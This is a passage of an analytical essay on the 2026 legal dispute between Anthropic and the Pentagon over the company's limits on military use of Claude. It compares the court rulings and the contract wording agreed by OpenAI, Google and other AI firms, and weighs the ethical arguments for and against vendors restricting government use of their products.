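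The majority accepted that the urgency entitled the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. It also held that any mistake about notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June, so the judges saw no reason to think an earlier hearing would have helped.

That is hard to reconcile with the same court's decision five weeks earlier in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. As Lin noted, the court said in that case that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond before the final decision would have made no difference. Anthropic did get a hearing of sorts before the appeals court ruled, but Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" in February and may have been less open to argument in June than before he announced it.

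### Henderson's dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she could see no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September she dissented on the meaning of the statute.

Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read these words and the law's history as describing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She therefore thought Anthropic's conduct fell outside the definition of a supply chain risk.

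She also pointed out that if declining to allow a use counts as manipulation, as the majority read it, any contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions is certain to meet the definition. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The wording gives each side some support. In the majority's favour, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a supplier can "extract data" without meaning any harm. Against the majority, if "manipulate" just means "control", nearly every software company manipulates its product, and the more specific words before it add very little. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats. Henderson has the better argument on the law's purpose,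 and probably on its text. But the majority's reading is possible, and judges often defer to the executive on national security.

### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252. That law requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and the 2018 law requires neither, so a company can meet the 2018 law's definition without meeting section 3252's. Neither court could overrule the other, because appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit.

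The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile because the same constitutional protection applies in both courts. They differ partly because the judges considered different measures. Lin considered Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's boycott together with the designation. Neither the ban nor the boycott makes much sense as protection for military systems, and both came with insults about the company's politics. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The refusal of a contract term more plausibly explains that exclusion, particularly since Hegseth had threatened it two days before Amodei's public statement.

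But this does not remove the conflict entirely. Lin found that the designation under section 3252 was also retaliatory, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day for largely the same reasons. One court thought he was punishing criticism, and the other thought he was responding to a failed negotiation. He may well have been doing both. If so, the result depends on how strictly judges require the government to prove that the criticism made no difference.

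### What a vendor may still do

Under Lin's ruling, a vendor may criticise the Pentagon and insist on its own limits without losing its other federal customers. Defence contractors may also use Claude in work unrelated to the military. Lin did not order anyone to use Claude, and the Pentagon can still refuse to buy from a vendor whose terms it dislikes or lawfully end that vendor's contract.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves a vendor free to refuse "any lawful use", but refusing can lose it more business. The Pentagon can not only decline to buy the product but also stop its contractors from using it in their work for the department. This matters most to a company that sells mainly through others, as Anthropic did. A vendor might reduce the risk by giving up any means of enforcing its limits, but the majority counted ordinary training as a form of control, and no AI developer can give that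 up.

The same reasoning could extend to robots. Boston Dynamics has the right to disable a misused Spot robot, which would "deny" a use more directly than anything Anthropic could do to a delivered model. The Pentagon has not publicly threatened Boston Dynamics with a designation, and before making one it would have to show that the law covers such a robot.

In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Even if Anthropic wins its case, the Pentagon could lawfully keep using the replacements.

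### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had let the Pentagon act without prior notice and had overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation. It also warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

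The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests, but Anthropic's chances are better because the panel was divided and read a statute in a broad new way. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

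In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her final August decision. Until a higher court changes one of the rulings, Anthropic can sell Claude to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

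## What did the companies that signed with the Pentagon agree to?

On 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. By the evening of 1 May, the Pentagon had announced such agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI. None of the eight agreements appears to be public in full. OpenAI has posted a few paragraphs of its agreement, and news reports have quoted parts of Google's. For the other six, little more than a phrase from a press release is public.

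### OpenAI's limits and its contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses of its technology that the company ruled out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two limits are much the same as Anthropic's.

The contract language that OpenAI published on the same page is weaker than the limit it announced. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon agrees not to let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a condition that was not in the announced limit.

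The condition removes much of the ban. No US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", testing and senior approval, but not human control of each attack. Once officials have approved a weapon that picks its own targets, it is hard to name a rule that still requires human control. The clause does cover a weapon that still needs their approval, because the directive leaves the choice of targets to an operator until they approve it.

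The contract narrows the limit on high-stakes decisions in the same way, applying it only to decisions that already need a human's approval under the same laws and policies.

Critics soon objected that the Pentagon had promised OpenAI little more than to obey existing rules. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argued that those rules have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of them whenever it likes. These criticisms are mostly right about weapons, but repeating a rule in a contract has some value to the vendor. A software company normally has no claim if the Pentagon ignores its own directive. With the rule in its contract, OpenAI could treat the same conduct as a breach, and it says it could then end the agreement.

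### Which version of the rules?

OpenAI said that later changes to the relevant laws and policies would not loosen the limits, because its contract refers to them "as they exist today". Astral Codex Ten replied that, under contract law, a promise to act lawfully normally follows the law as it changes.

The published wording gives OpenAI only limited support. It cites one policy by date, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons refers only to "Department policy", with no date, so a reader would probably conclude that this reference follows the policy as it changes. The contract also names surveillance laws of 1947 and 1978, but lawyers cite statutes by their original year even after Congress has amended them many times, so those years don't tie the contract to a particular version of the laws.

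This could soon matter, because the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June. If the revised version relaxes both testing and human control, OpenAI will have a good argument that the old testing standards still bind the Pentagon, but a poor argument that the old rules on human control do. An unpublished part of the contract may settle the question.

### The surveillance amendment

The first version of the contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Almost any internal procedure would count as a constraint, and it was unclear whether "private" covered information that anyone can buy. US agencies may buy commercial data, such as phone location records, from brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that feeding such data to an AI system could in practice be mass surveillance of Americans and still be lawful.

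After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon, and OpenAI posted new language on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not formally signed it.

Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberately tracking Americans with commercially bought data. The law doesn't seem to go that far, so the complaint that OpenAI had only restated existing rules no longer applies to this part of the contract. The amendment doesn't contain the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American could violate it.

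The ban still has two weaknesses. It begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a Pentagon lawyer could cite to argue that lawful surveillance is still allowed. It also covers only intentional surveillance, and an analyst who searches a foreign data set and turns up thousands of Americans has not deliberately tracked any of them. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow this incidental surveillance.

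OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the amendment text OpenAI posted, and The Intercept noted in March that it might not be binding. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, promised a fuller explanation of the contract but later told a critic on X that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language with you".

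In September OpenAI told the same outlet that its limits were in the signed agreement. Its spokesperson described one as "no use of OpenAI technology" to "direct autonomous weapons systems". That description matches the limit OpenAI had announced but omits the condition in the clause it had published. Either the contract has become stricter since February, or OpenAI was still describing it as stricter than it is.

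### Google's "should not"

Google reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon in late April and has confirmed the deal. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* described it as an extension of an existing contract that lets the Pentagon connect to Google's Gemini models on classified networks. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" term to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

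The detailed wording is less certain because it comes from a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify, according to Ynetnews' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon*. Google's public statement uses several of the same phrases, which makes the report more credible.

Under Google's clause, as reported, the system "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The part on weapons includes "target selection" in parentheses, which OpenAI's published clause does not mention. Google's wording covers more military work than OpenAI's but binds the Pentagon less, because "should not" reads as a recommendation in a contract, whereas "shall not" and "will not" normally create a duty. Legal experts told Nolan that the sentence puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

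"Not intended for" is an even weaker limit, because it describes the product's purpose without restricting what the customer does with it. The phrase may be more useful to Google as a defence. If Gemini helped to kill the wrong people, Google could argue that the Pentagon had used the model for something it was never meant to do.

The grammar is also ambiguous, since the phrase about human oversight may apply only to the weapons or to the surveillance as well. If it applies to both, Google has no objection to mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone suitable supervises it.

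The agreement also reportedly denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Few suppliers have such a right, but the clause makes it harder for Google to argue that "should not" was meant as a ban, because banning a lawful use would be a kind of veto.

Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that interfered with a lawful use. He found no such duty in the published part of OpenAI's contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock was more cautious because OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract, and other provisions might undo the assurances in that part.

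### xAI and the agreements of 1 May

Elon Musk's xAI reached its agreement in February, a few days before OpenAI did. Nolan reported that xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and she mentions no exceptions. No clause from the agreement is public. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the Pentagon's May list names SpaceX instead.

The Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google already had agreements. Advisor Perspectives (2026) listed Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection AI as new signatories, and reported that defence officials had been trying to widen the terms of use since autumn 2025.

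The War Department's press release announcing the deals, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes all eight as covering "lawful operational use" but quotes none of their clauses. Hashim (2026), in *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears*, wrote that some of the contracts require human oversight of autonomous missions. Without the wording, it is impossible to tell whether that requirement is a firm ban, a version of Google's "should not" or a reference to the Pentagon's own policy.

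The eight companies also supply different things, so the same phrase may have different effects. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter in July, and she asked why the Pentagon had chosen it. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that can host other developers' models, and a host that has agreed to allow every lawful use has little reason to pass a developer's limits on to the Pentagon.

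### How the wordings apply to two cases

These texts differ most clearly on two of the four uses in the opening section: software that selects people and fires on them by itself, and a model that ranks targets for a person to approve. The table compares the known wordings with an unconditional ban like the one Anthropic tried to keep. A question mark again means real doubt.

| Wording | Software selects and fires | Model ranks, person approves | If the Pentagon relaxes its policy |
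|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall not be used" for autonomous weapons, with no condition | Forbids | Allows | The ban stays the same |
| OpenAI: not where law or policy "requires human control" | Allows (?) once officials approve the weapon | Allows | The ban shrinks |
| Google, as reported: "not intended for", "should not" | Discourages, without a clear duty | Allows if oversight is "appropriate" | The words stay, but "appropriate" may come to mean less |
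| "Lawful operational use" alone | Allows if lawful | Allows if lawful | There is no separate limit to change |

If the Pentagon revised its directive to let a commander release a swarm of armed drones over a town and have software choose the targets, OpenAI's published clause would not forbid the use of its model in the swarm, because no policy would require human control any longer. An unconditional ban would still forbid that use. Google could object that nobody was appropriately overseeing the choice of targets, but the Pentagon could reply that the commander's decision to release the swarm was enough oversight.

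A company with only a "lawful use" term might be worse off than OpenAI even under the current directive. The directive is departmental policy, and breaking it does not necessarily make a use of software unlawful. If a unit built an autonomous weapon without the required approvals, OpenAI could cite its clause on "Department policy". xAI would have to identify a law the unit had broken, unless its contract has a similar clause.

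All the wordings allow a model to rank targets if a person really decides, but they offer little protection when human approval becomes a formality. OpenAI's contract forbids the system to "assume" decisions that need human approval, so the company could argue that a model has in practice assumed those decisions if all its suggestions are approved. Google could point to the reference to target selection in its own wording. But none of the published or reported wording sets a minimum time or standard of evidence for an approval.

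Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to fill that gap with a "five-second rule" that would give the operator at least a few seconds to think, Axios reported. Five seconds would be enough to notice an obvious mistake on a screen, but not to find out whether a building is a school.

### Safeguards in place of bans

OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards make up for the softer wording, and that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The three safeguards are running the models only in the cloud, keeping control of its own safety systems, and involving staff with security clearances.

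Under the first safeguard, OpenAI does not put its models on "edge" devices, computers in the field such as one inside a drone. The company claims that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. A drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link would need one, but a model in a data centre could also choose targets and send them to armed drones over a network without anyone approving them. OpenAI also gives up little at present, since a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run inside something like a drone. The safeguard will restrict the company more if smaller models become good enough.

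The second safeguard, potentially the strongest, is a set of safety systems that run alongside the model, over which OpenAI says it has "full discretion". They include classifiers, which flag or block certain requests. OpenAI expects the systems to let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon keeps to the limits. Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude, so OpenAI would have a large advantage if its systems work as described. It would still be hard for them to classify a request that looks the same whether a person or a weapon acts on the answer.

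There is some evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after The Intercept sued for records, that called for "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of the contract with the same contract number. OpenAI replied that the document containing the phrase was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the final, signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI.

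The dispute over the draft is unresolved, but either way the Pentagon appears to have asked for the phrase. The request may have had an innocent purpose. A model that refuses legitimate work is a nuisance, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude, and a developer can reduce mistaken refusals without dropping its limits. But the word "minimal" makes no distinction between mistaken refusals and correct ones.

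OpenAI's discretion is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a security risk partly because the company might disable Claude or make it refuse a task during an operation. A company that runs filters on a live system could do that far more easily. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or the full contract may give OpenAI less discretion than OpenAI has described. The White House's June memorandum gives the Pentagon another reason to narrow that discretion.

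OpenAI describes its cleared staff as "in the loop", but nothing it has published gives them a say in individual attacks. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes an amendment of 27 February under which OpenAI engineers help government employees install and use the system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. They may well notice misuse there, but their main job is to make the system useful to the people they would have to report. OpenAI also promised to involve safety researchers, who would be better placed to object.

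The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The title doesn't show whether OpenAI oversees the Pentagon's use or the Pentagon oversees OpenAI's system. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but that is weak evidence of a difference, because by September the government had not handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

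In their July 2025 agreements with the Pentagon, which the 2026 deals expanded, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also agreed to forecast risks from their upcoming models and to advise on military AI strategy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. Developers know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't, which is a reason to make them share that information, but someone else could still judge the risk.

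### What an outsider could check

OpenAI called its deal an "agreement" and a "contract" without identifying its legal form, and Lawfare warned that any analysis was incomplete without that information and the full text. The legal form is partly clear from documents that The Intercept obtained, which treat the classified work as an amendment to the 2025 agreement. According to the journalist Poulson, the 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", which falls outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules and is exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending site. The usual rules on disputes and on which document takes precedence therefore don't apply automatically, and OpenAI's remedies depend largely on terms that it negotiated but has not published.

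Warren complained that the Pentagon had given legislators no details beyond the phrase about lawful use. She asked for the full terms by 20 July. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company terms that it had refused to offer Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between February and May. The answers would show how much of the difference between the companies was in their contracts and how much was in their announcements.

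To judge whether the safeguards work, an outsider would need to know the contracts' wording, how many requests OpenAI's classifiers had blocked, whether a blocked user could get the decision reversed, and how often the government had asked Google to loosen a filter. The companies could not publish the requests, but the Pentagon's inspector general could examine them and release the totals. OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials. The group might help its members settle disputes, but it would not tell the public about them.

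By early December 2026, none of the eight companies appears to have publicly accused the Pentagon of breaking its agreement. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon has complied, because a supplier may not know about a breach. On networks cut off from the internet, Google cannot see what users ask or how they use the answers, according to The Next Web. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

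## Should vendors limit what governments do with their products?

Whether vendors should limit what governments do with their products involves at least three claims, though both sides in the Anthropic dispute tended to treat it as a single question. A vendor may claim that it can decline to sell to a government, sell on condition that the government avoids certain uses, or control operations by approving or blocking particular uses as they come up. Most of the usual arguments apply to only one or two of these claims.

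### Declining, limiting and controlling

Almost nobody denies that a company may decline a sale. Even Thayer, who supported the government in court, wrote that a company may criticise the government "and decline its business". He objects to a company that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His colleague at the America First Policy Institute, O'Neill (2026), goes further in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, arguing that a company that sells into the defence market can't then claim a right to decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

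Thayer calls this a veto, while Anthropic called it a contract term. The two differ a good deal in practice. Elon Musk was deciding about one operation when he declined, by his own account, to switch on Starlink satellite coverage for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. With a contractual ban on autonomous weapons, a commander can read the terms months ahead and buy another product for the forbidden job, and nobody at the company needs to know about the operation.

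A vendor that can switch off its product whenever it believes the customer has broken the rules has some control over operations, even if it never sought any, while one that can only sue afterwards has none. Control therefore depends less on the contract's wording than on who runs the computers. OpenAI accepted softer wording than Anthropic wanted, but if its account of its safety filters is right, it has more control over what the Pentagon does.

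Defenders of limits often argue that if a company may refuse to sell at all, it may also refuse only two uses and sell for the rest. That reasoning is usually sound, but it fails when the condition concerns something that is none of the seller's business. A landlord, for example, may refuse to let a flat but may not require the tenant to vote for a particular party. O'Neill and Thayer in effect argue that the conduct of war is likewise none of a vendor's business. But Anthropic's limits concerned only what the Pentagon did with Claude. A clause forbidding the Pentagon to use anybody's autonomous weapons would be much closer to the landlord's condition.

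### What the maker knows

Anthropic argues that a developer should keep its model out of autonomous weapons because its engineers have seen more of the model's mistakes than any customer has. Nobody can fully predict the mistakes that current models make, and in an autonomous weapon, a mistake can kill people before anyone notices. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars who supported Anthropic in court, contrasted the state of this technology with Waymo's standard of "demonstrably safe AI" for its self-driving cars. A weapon arguably needs a stricter standard, since an enemy will try to fool it.

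Two of the judges who ruled against Anthropic also worried about unpredictability. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They took this as a reason to let the Pentagon treat the vendor as a risk. But an unpredictable model could fire unexpectedly as well as refuse to fire, which is a reason to keep any company's model out of autonomous weapons.

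An obvious reply is that a vendor's expertise justifies a warning but not a ban. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition its maker never tested it on. The Pentagon could likewise ask for the error rates and decide for itself. It knows the battlefield, runs its own tests and has to compare a faulty weapon with the alternatives, including tired soldiers.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a patient can agree to an untested treatment, but people who live near a target can't agree to an untested weapon. That is a good reason for someone other than the buyer to check the weapon, but not necessarily the seller. A limit that ended once a model had passed an independent body's tests would fit Anthropic's reason better than a permanent ban. That reason also gives little support to the company's other limit, on mass surveillance, because a more reliable model would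 make surveillance more effective.

Anthropic's worry about reliability may also apply to uses it allows. Five human rights and technology groups made this point in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), which supported neither party. They noted that Anthropic admits its models can confidently give wrong information. Yet the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find and select targets, relied on Claude at the time of the dispute.

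The groups argued that the laws of war require careful checks before each attack. They wrote that AI has cut the time from finding a target to striking it from days or weeks to seconds, and that proper checks would use up most of the time saved. They concluded that an army can get the full gain in speed only by breaking the law.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because software can shorten the search for targets without shortening the final check. But the number of trained reviewers limits the total time available for checks. If ten officers each work 12 hours and divide the targets among themselves, they can spend 72 minutes on each of 100 targets, or about seven minutes on each of 1,000.

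Some of the groups' evidence is weaker. They cite a study in which leading models, including one of Anthropic's, chose nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated war games. That result is alarming, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can tell a lorry from a missile launcher. They also cite the American bombing of a girls' school in Iran, which reportedly resulted from outdated targeting data. A hurried human reviewer might miss such an error as easily as a model would, so the bombing supports the groups' worry about too little time more than their worry about AI.

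### Sharing in a wrong

The Catholic scholars also argued that some lawful uses of a tool are still wrong, and that a supplier can reasonably refuse them. In their view, an attack can be just only if a person judges that this particular use of force is proportionate and respects the immunity of civilians. When a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, no person makes that judgement, so more reliable software would not make the weapon acceptable. This argument goes further than Anthropic's objection, which was to the technology's present state.

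Defenders of autonomous weapons can answer that a commander makes the judgement in advance by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon. That is plausible for a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship on the open sea, but much less so for a weapon used in a town, where the people near a target change from minute to minute.

Even if a use is wrong, the army commits the wrong, so the vendor's share in it needs explaining. Catholic ethics distinguishes *formal* cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, from *material* cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing it. 50 Catholic Theologians and Ethicists (2016) cited writings on the distinction in an earlier Supreme Court case unrelated to weapons. On this view, formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be acceptable if the helper has a serious enough reason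 and the contribution is remote enough. Supplying an army with payroll software is remote from any particular attack, while adjusting the model that ranks its targets is much closer, whatever the company's engineers intend.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz puts less weight on how much a helper contributed. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome. He still holds the crews accountable because they intentionally took part in what the group did. On that view, engineers who work with military officers on a targeting system share responsibility for its results. It is less clear that a company takes part in what its customers do when it sells the same product to everyone.

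In *Assessing Arms Makers' Corporate Social Responsibility* (2007), Edmund Byrne argued that arms makers should answer for the foreseeable results of what they sell, including in court. He rejected their usual defense that they serve the state, which bears the responsibility, because many large American arms companies are political powers in their own right and not just agents of the government. AI companies that lobby over military policy would also have difficulty claiming that they merely serve the state.

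A supplier can be guilty of a customer's crime even if the product has ordinary uses. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the insecticide Zyklon B to concentration camps. The main question was whether he knew that the camps were killing people with it. The precedent is extreme, but the Abolitionist Law Center (2026), one of the five groups behind the human rights brief, warned that Anthropic and its officers risk prosecution over the military's use of Claude. A conviction seems unlikely, because a prosecutor would have to prove a war crime, establish what Claude contributed and show what the officers knew, and the company can't see how the Pentagon uses its model. Still, the risk gives a vendor a selfish reason not to let its customer alone decide what counts as "lawful".

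A contractual limit can reduce a vendor's responsibility for a customer's wrongdoing by showing that the vendor doesn't want the forbidden use and by making that use harder. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) ask companies to use whatever leverage they have over a business partner that violates rights, and to consider ending the relationship if that fails. But a company could write a limit, avoid finding out whether the customer obeys it, and keep accepting payment. If credible reports then described the forbidden use, the clause would do little to excuse the company.

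One objection to company-wide limits is that corporations, unlike people, may not have consciences. An engineer who objects to a project can ask for other work, as Microsoft allowed, or resign, but a company-wide limit imposes the founders' scruples on employees and shareholders who may disagree. That is true, but almost every decision a company makes about its products is imposed on people who may disagree. Anthropic's investors also had fair warning, because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit with a stated public purpose.

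A group of free-speech and civil liberties organisations defended Anthropic in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). They argued that people at the company decided what Claude would say, analyse and refuse, that these decisions are a form of expression, and that the government therefore may not punish the company for keeping them.

That argument fits a language model better than a robot, and it is stronger for refusals that a developer trains into a model than for a clause about how a customer may use the model's answers. It concerns what the government may do to a vendor, so a court could accept it in full without showing that the vendor's limits were wise.

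### "Somebody else will sell it"

If a competitor will supply the same thing, a company that refuses seems to protect nobody and lose its influence. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined an argument of this kind in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but an older colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this overlooked the importance of George himself doing the work, against commitments central to his life. A company can use the colleague's reasoning to argue that a vendor with scruples is better for the world than one without them.

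Jonathan Glover gave more weight to results in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), but warned against counting small effects as nothing. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Refusals to sell can add up in the same way. One vendor's refusal may only delay an army, but a project might stop if all the best vendors refused.

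The Anthropic case partly supports the sceptics, because the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work to other models within months. But Anthropic's refusal probably influenced what the replacement vendors promised. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to announce its own limits or tighten its surveillance clause. The gain was modest, because OpenAI's published wording on weapons is weak.

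### Who decides how a war is fought

The government's supporters argue mainly from democratic accountability, since voters can remove the officials who run a war but not a company's executives. In their view, a vendor that forbids a lawful use takes some of the decision-making away from those officials, so the government should be able to buy the product for every lawful use. In April, after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In 2022, Ghost Robotics made a milder version of this argument against the robot makers' pledge.

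This argument is convincing against a vendor that wants to approve operations. It is weaker against a contract limit, which only bars the Pentagon from using that vendor's product. The Pentagon may still use autonomous weapons or build its own software for them.

Elected lawmakers also chose to have the government buy on commercial terms, and TechNet's brief pointed out that Congress pushed the Pentagon further towards this in the defence law for 2026. An official who accepts a vendor's standard licence is therefore following a policy that Congress set. Congress was presumably thinking about price and speed, not autonomous weapons, so the policy hardly amounts to approval of Anthropic's limits. But it is harder to argue that a vendor's terms intrude on democratic government when Congress chose to buy on such terms.

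"Lawful" is also a less democratic standard than it sounds. The Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, and FIRE's brief describes the demand as access for any purpose the department "deems" lawful. If a use is secret, voters can't hold anyone accountable for it.

The democratic argument against vendor limits becomes stronger as the number of vendors falls. If three companies made all the best models and all three banned the same use, they would in effect have set national policy. When only one vendor sets a limit, the government can buy from another, so the limit respects the government's choice but may achieve little. It might achieve a lot if every vendor adopted it, but the government would then have good reason to object.

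Microsoft and 22 former high-ranking military officials sided with Anthropic in court and asked a judge to block the designation, Newsday reported. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed an open letter that called the use of this power against an American company "a profound departure from its intended purpose", according to Gizmodo. But they were objecting to the penalty. Someone could think the Pentagon should have bought another model instead of penalizing Anthropic and still think the company's limits were a mistake.

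### Depending on a supplier

An army trains and plans around the equipment it has. Commanders can't rely on equipment if the supplier might withdraw it or object to how it is used, and finding this out during a battle could get people killed. O'Neill argues that once a company is "materially intertwined" with national security, the government may treat conditions and uncertainty as supply chain problems in themselves. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope 2026), a legal article on the Pentagon's rights in AI systems, argues that to meet new threats, the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the right to modify the systems it buys, with or without their participation.

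This is a serious argument against giving vendors an off switch. A fixed limit is less dangerous, and the Pentagon can reduce the danger further by negotiating. It can insist on keeping a delivered model for a set period after any dispute, on long notice before the vendor withdraws, and on having a second supplier. Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover. These arrangements cost money. No two models behave exactly alike, so the Pentagon would have to test both and train people on both. But a military needs such precautions anyway, because a vendor can also go bankrupt, raise its prices or drop a product that no longer sells.

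The argument about dependence also conflicts with the argument that somebody else will step in. A vendor's refusal endangers the army only if other suppliers can't easily replace the vendor, and in that case the refusal also affects what the army does. Both arguments can be partly true at different times, since a model that takes a year to replace may be indispensable this month. This suggests that how much notice a vendor gives before withdrawing its product matters more to an army's safety than whether the vendor has ethical limits.

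A government can also create the disruption it fears. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that NATO and intelligence allies had built Anthropic's models into shared systems. Britain's defence ministry gets them mainly through Palantir. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic, these allies had to ask whether they could keep using the models, how soon Washington might demand their removal and who would pay for it. The allies had no part in the contract dispute, and Anthropic had not withdrawn anything from them.

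### Rivals without limits

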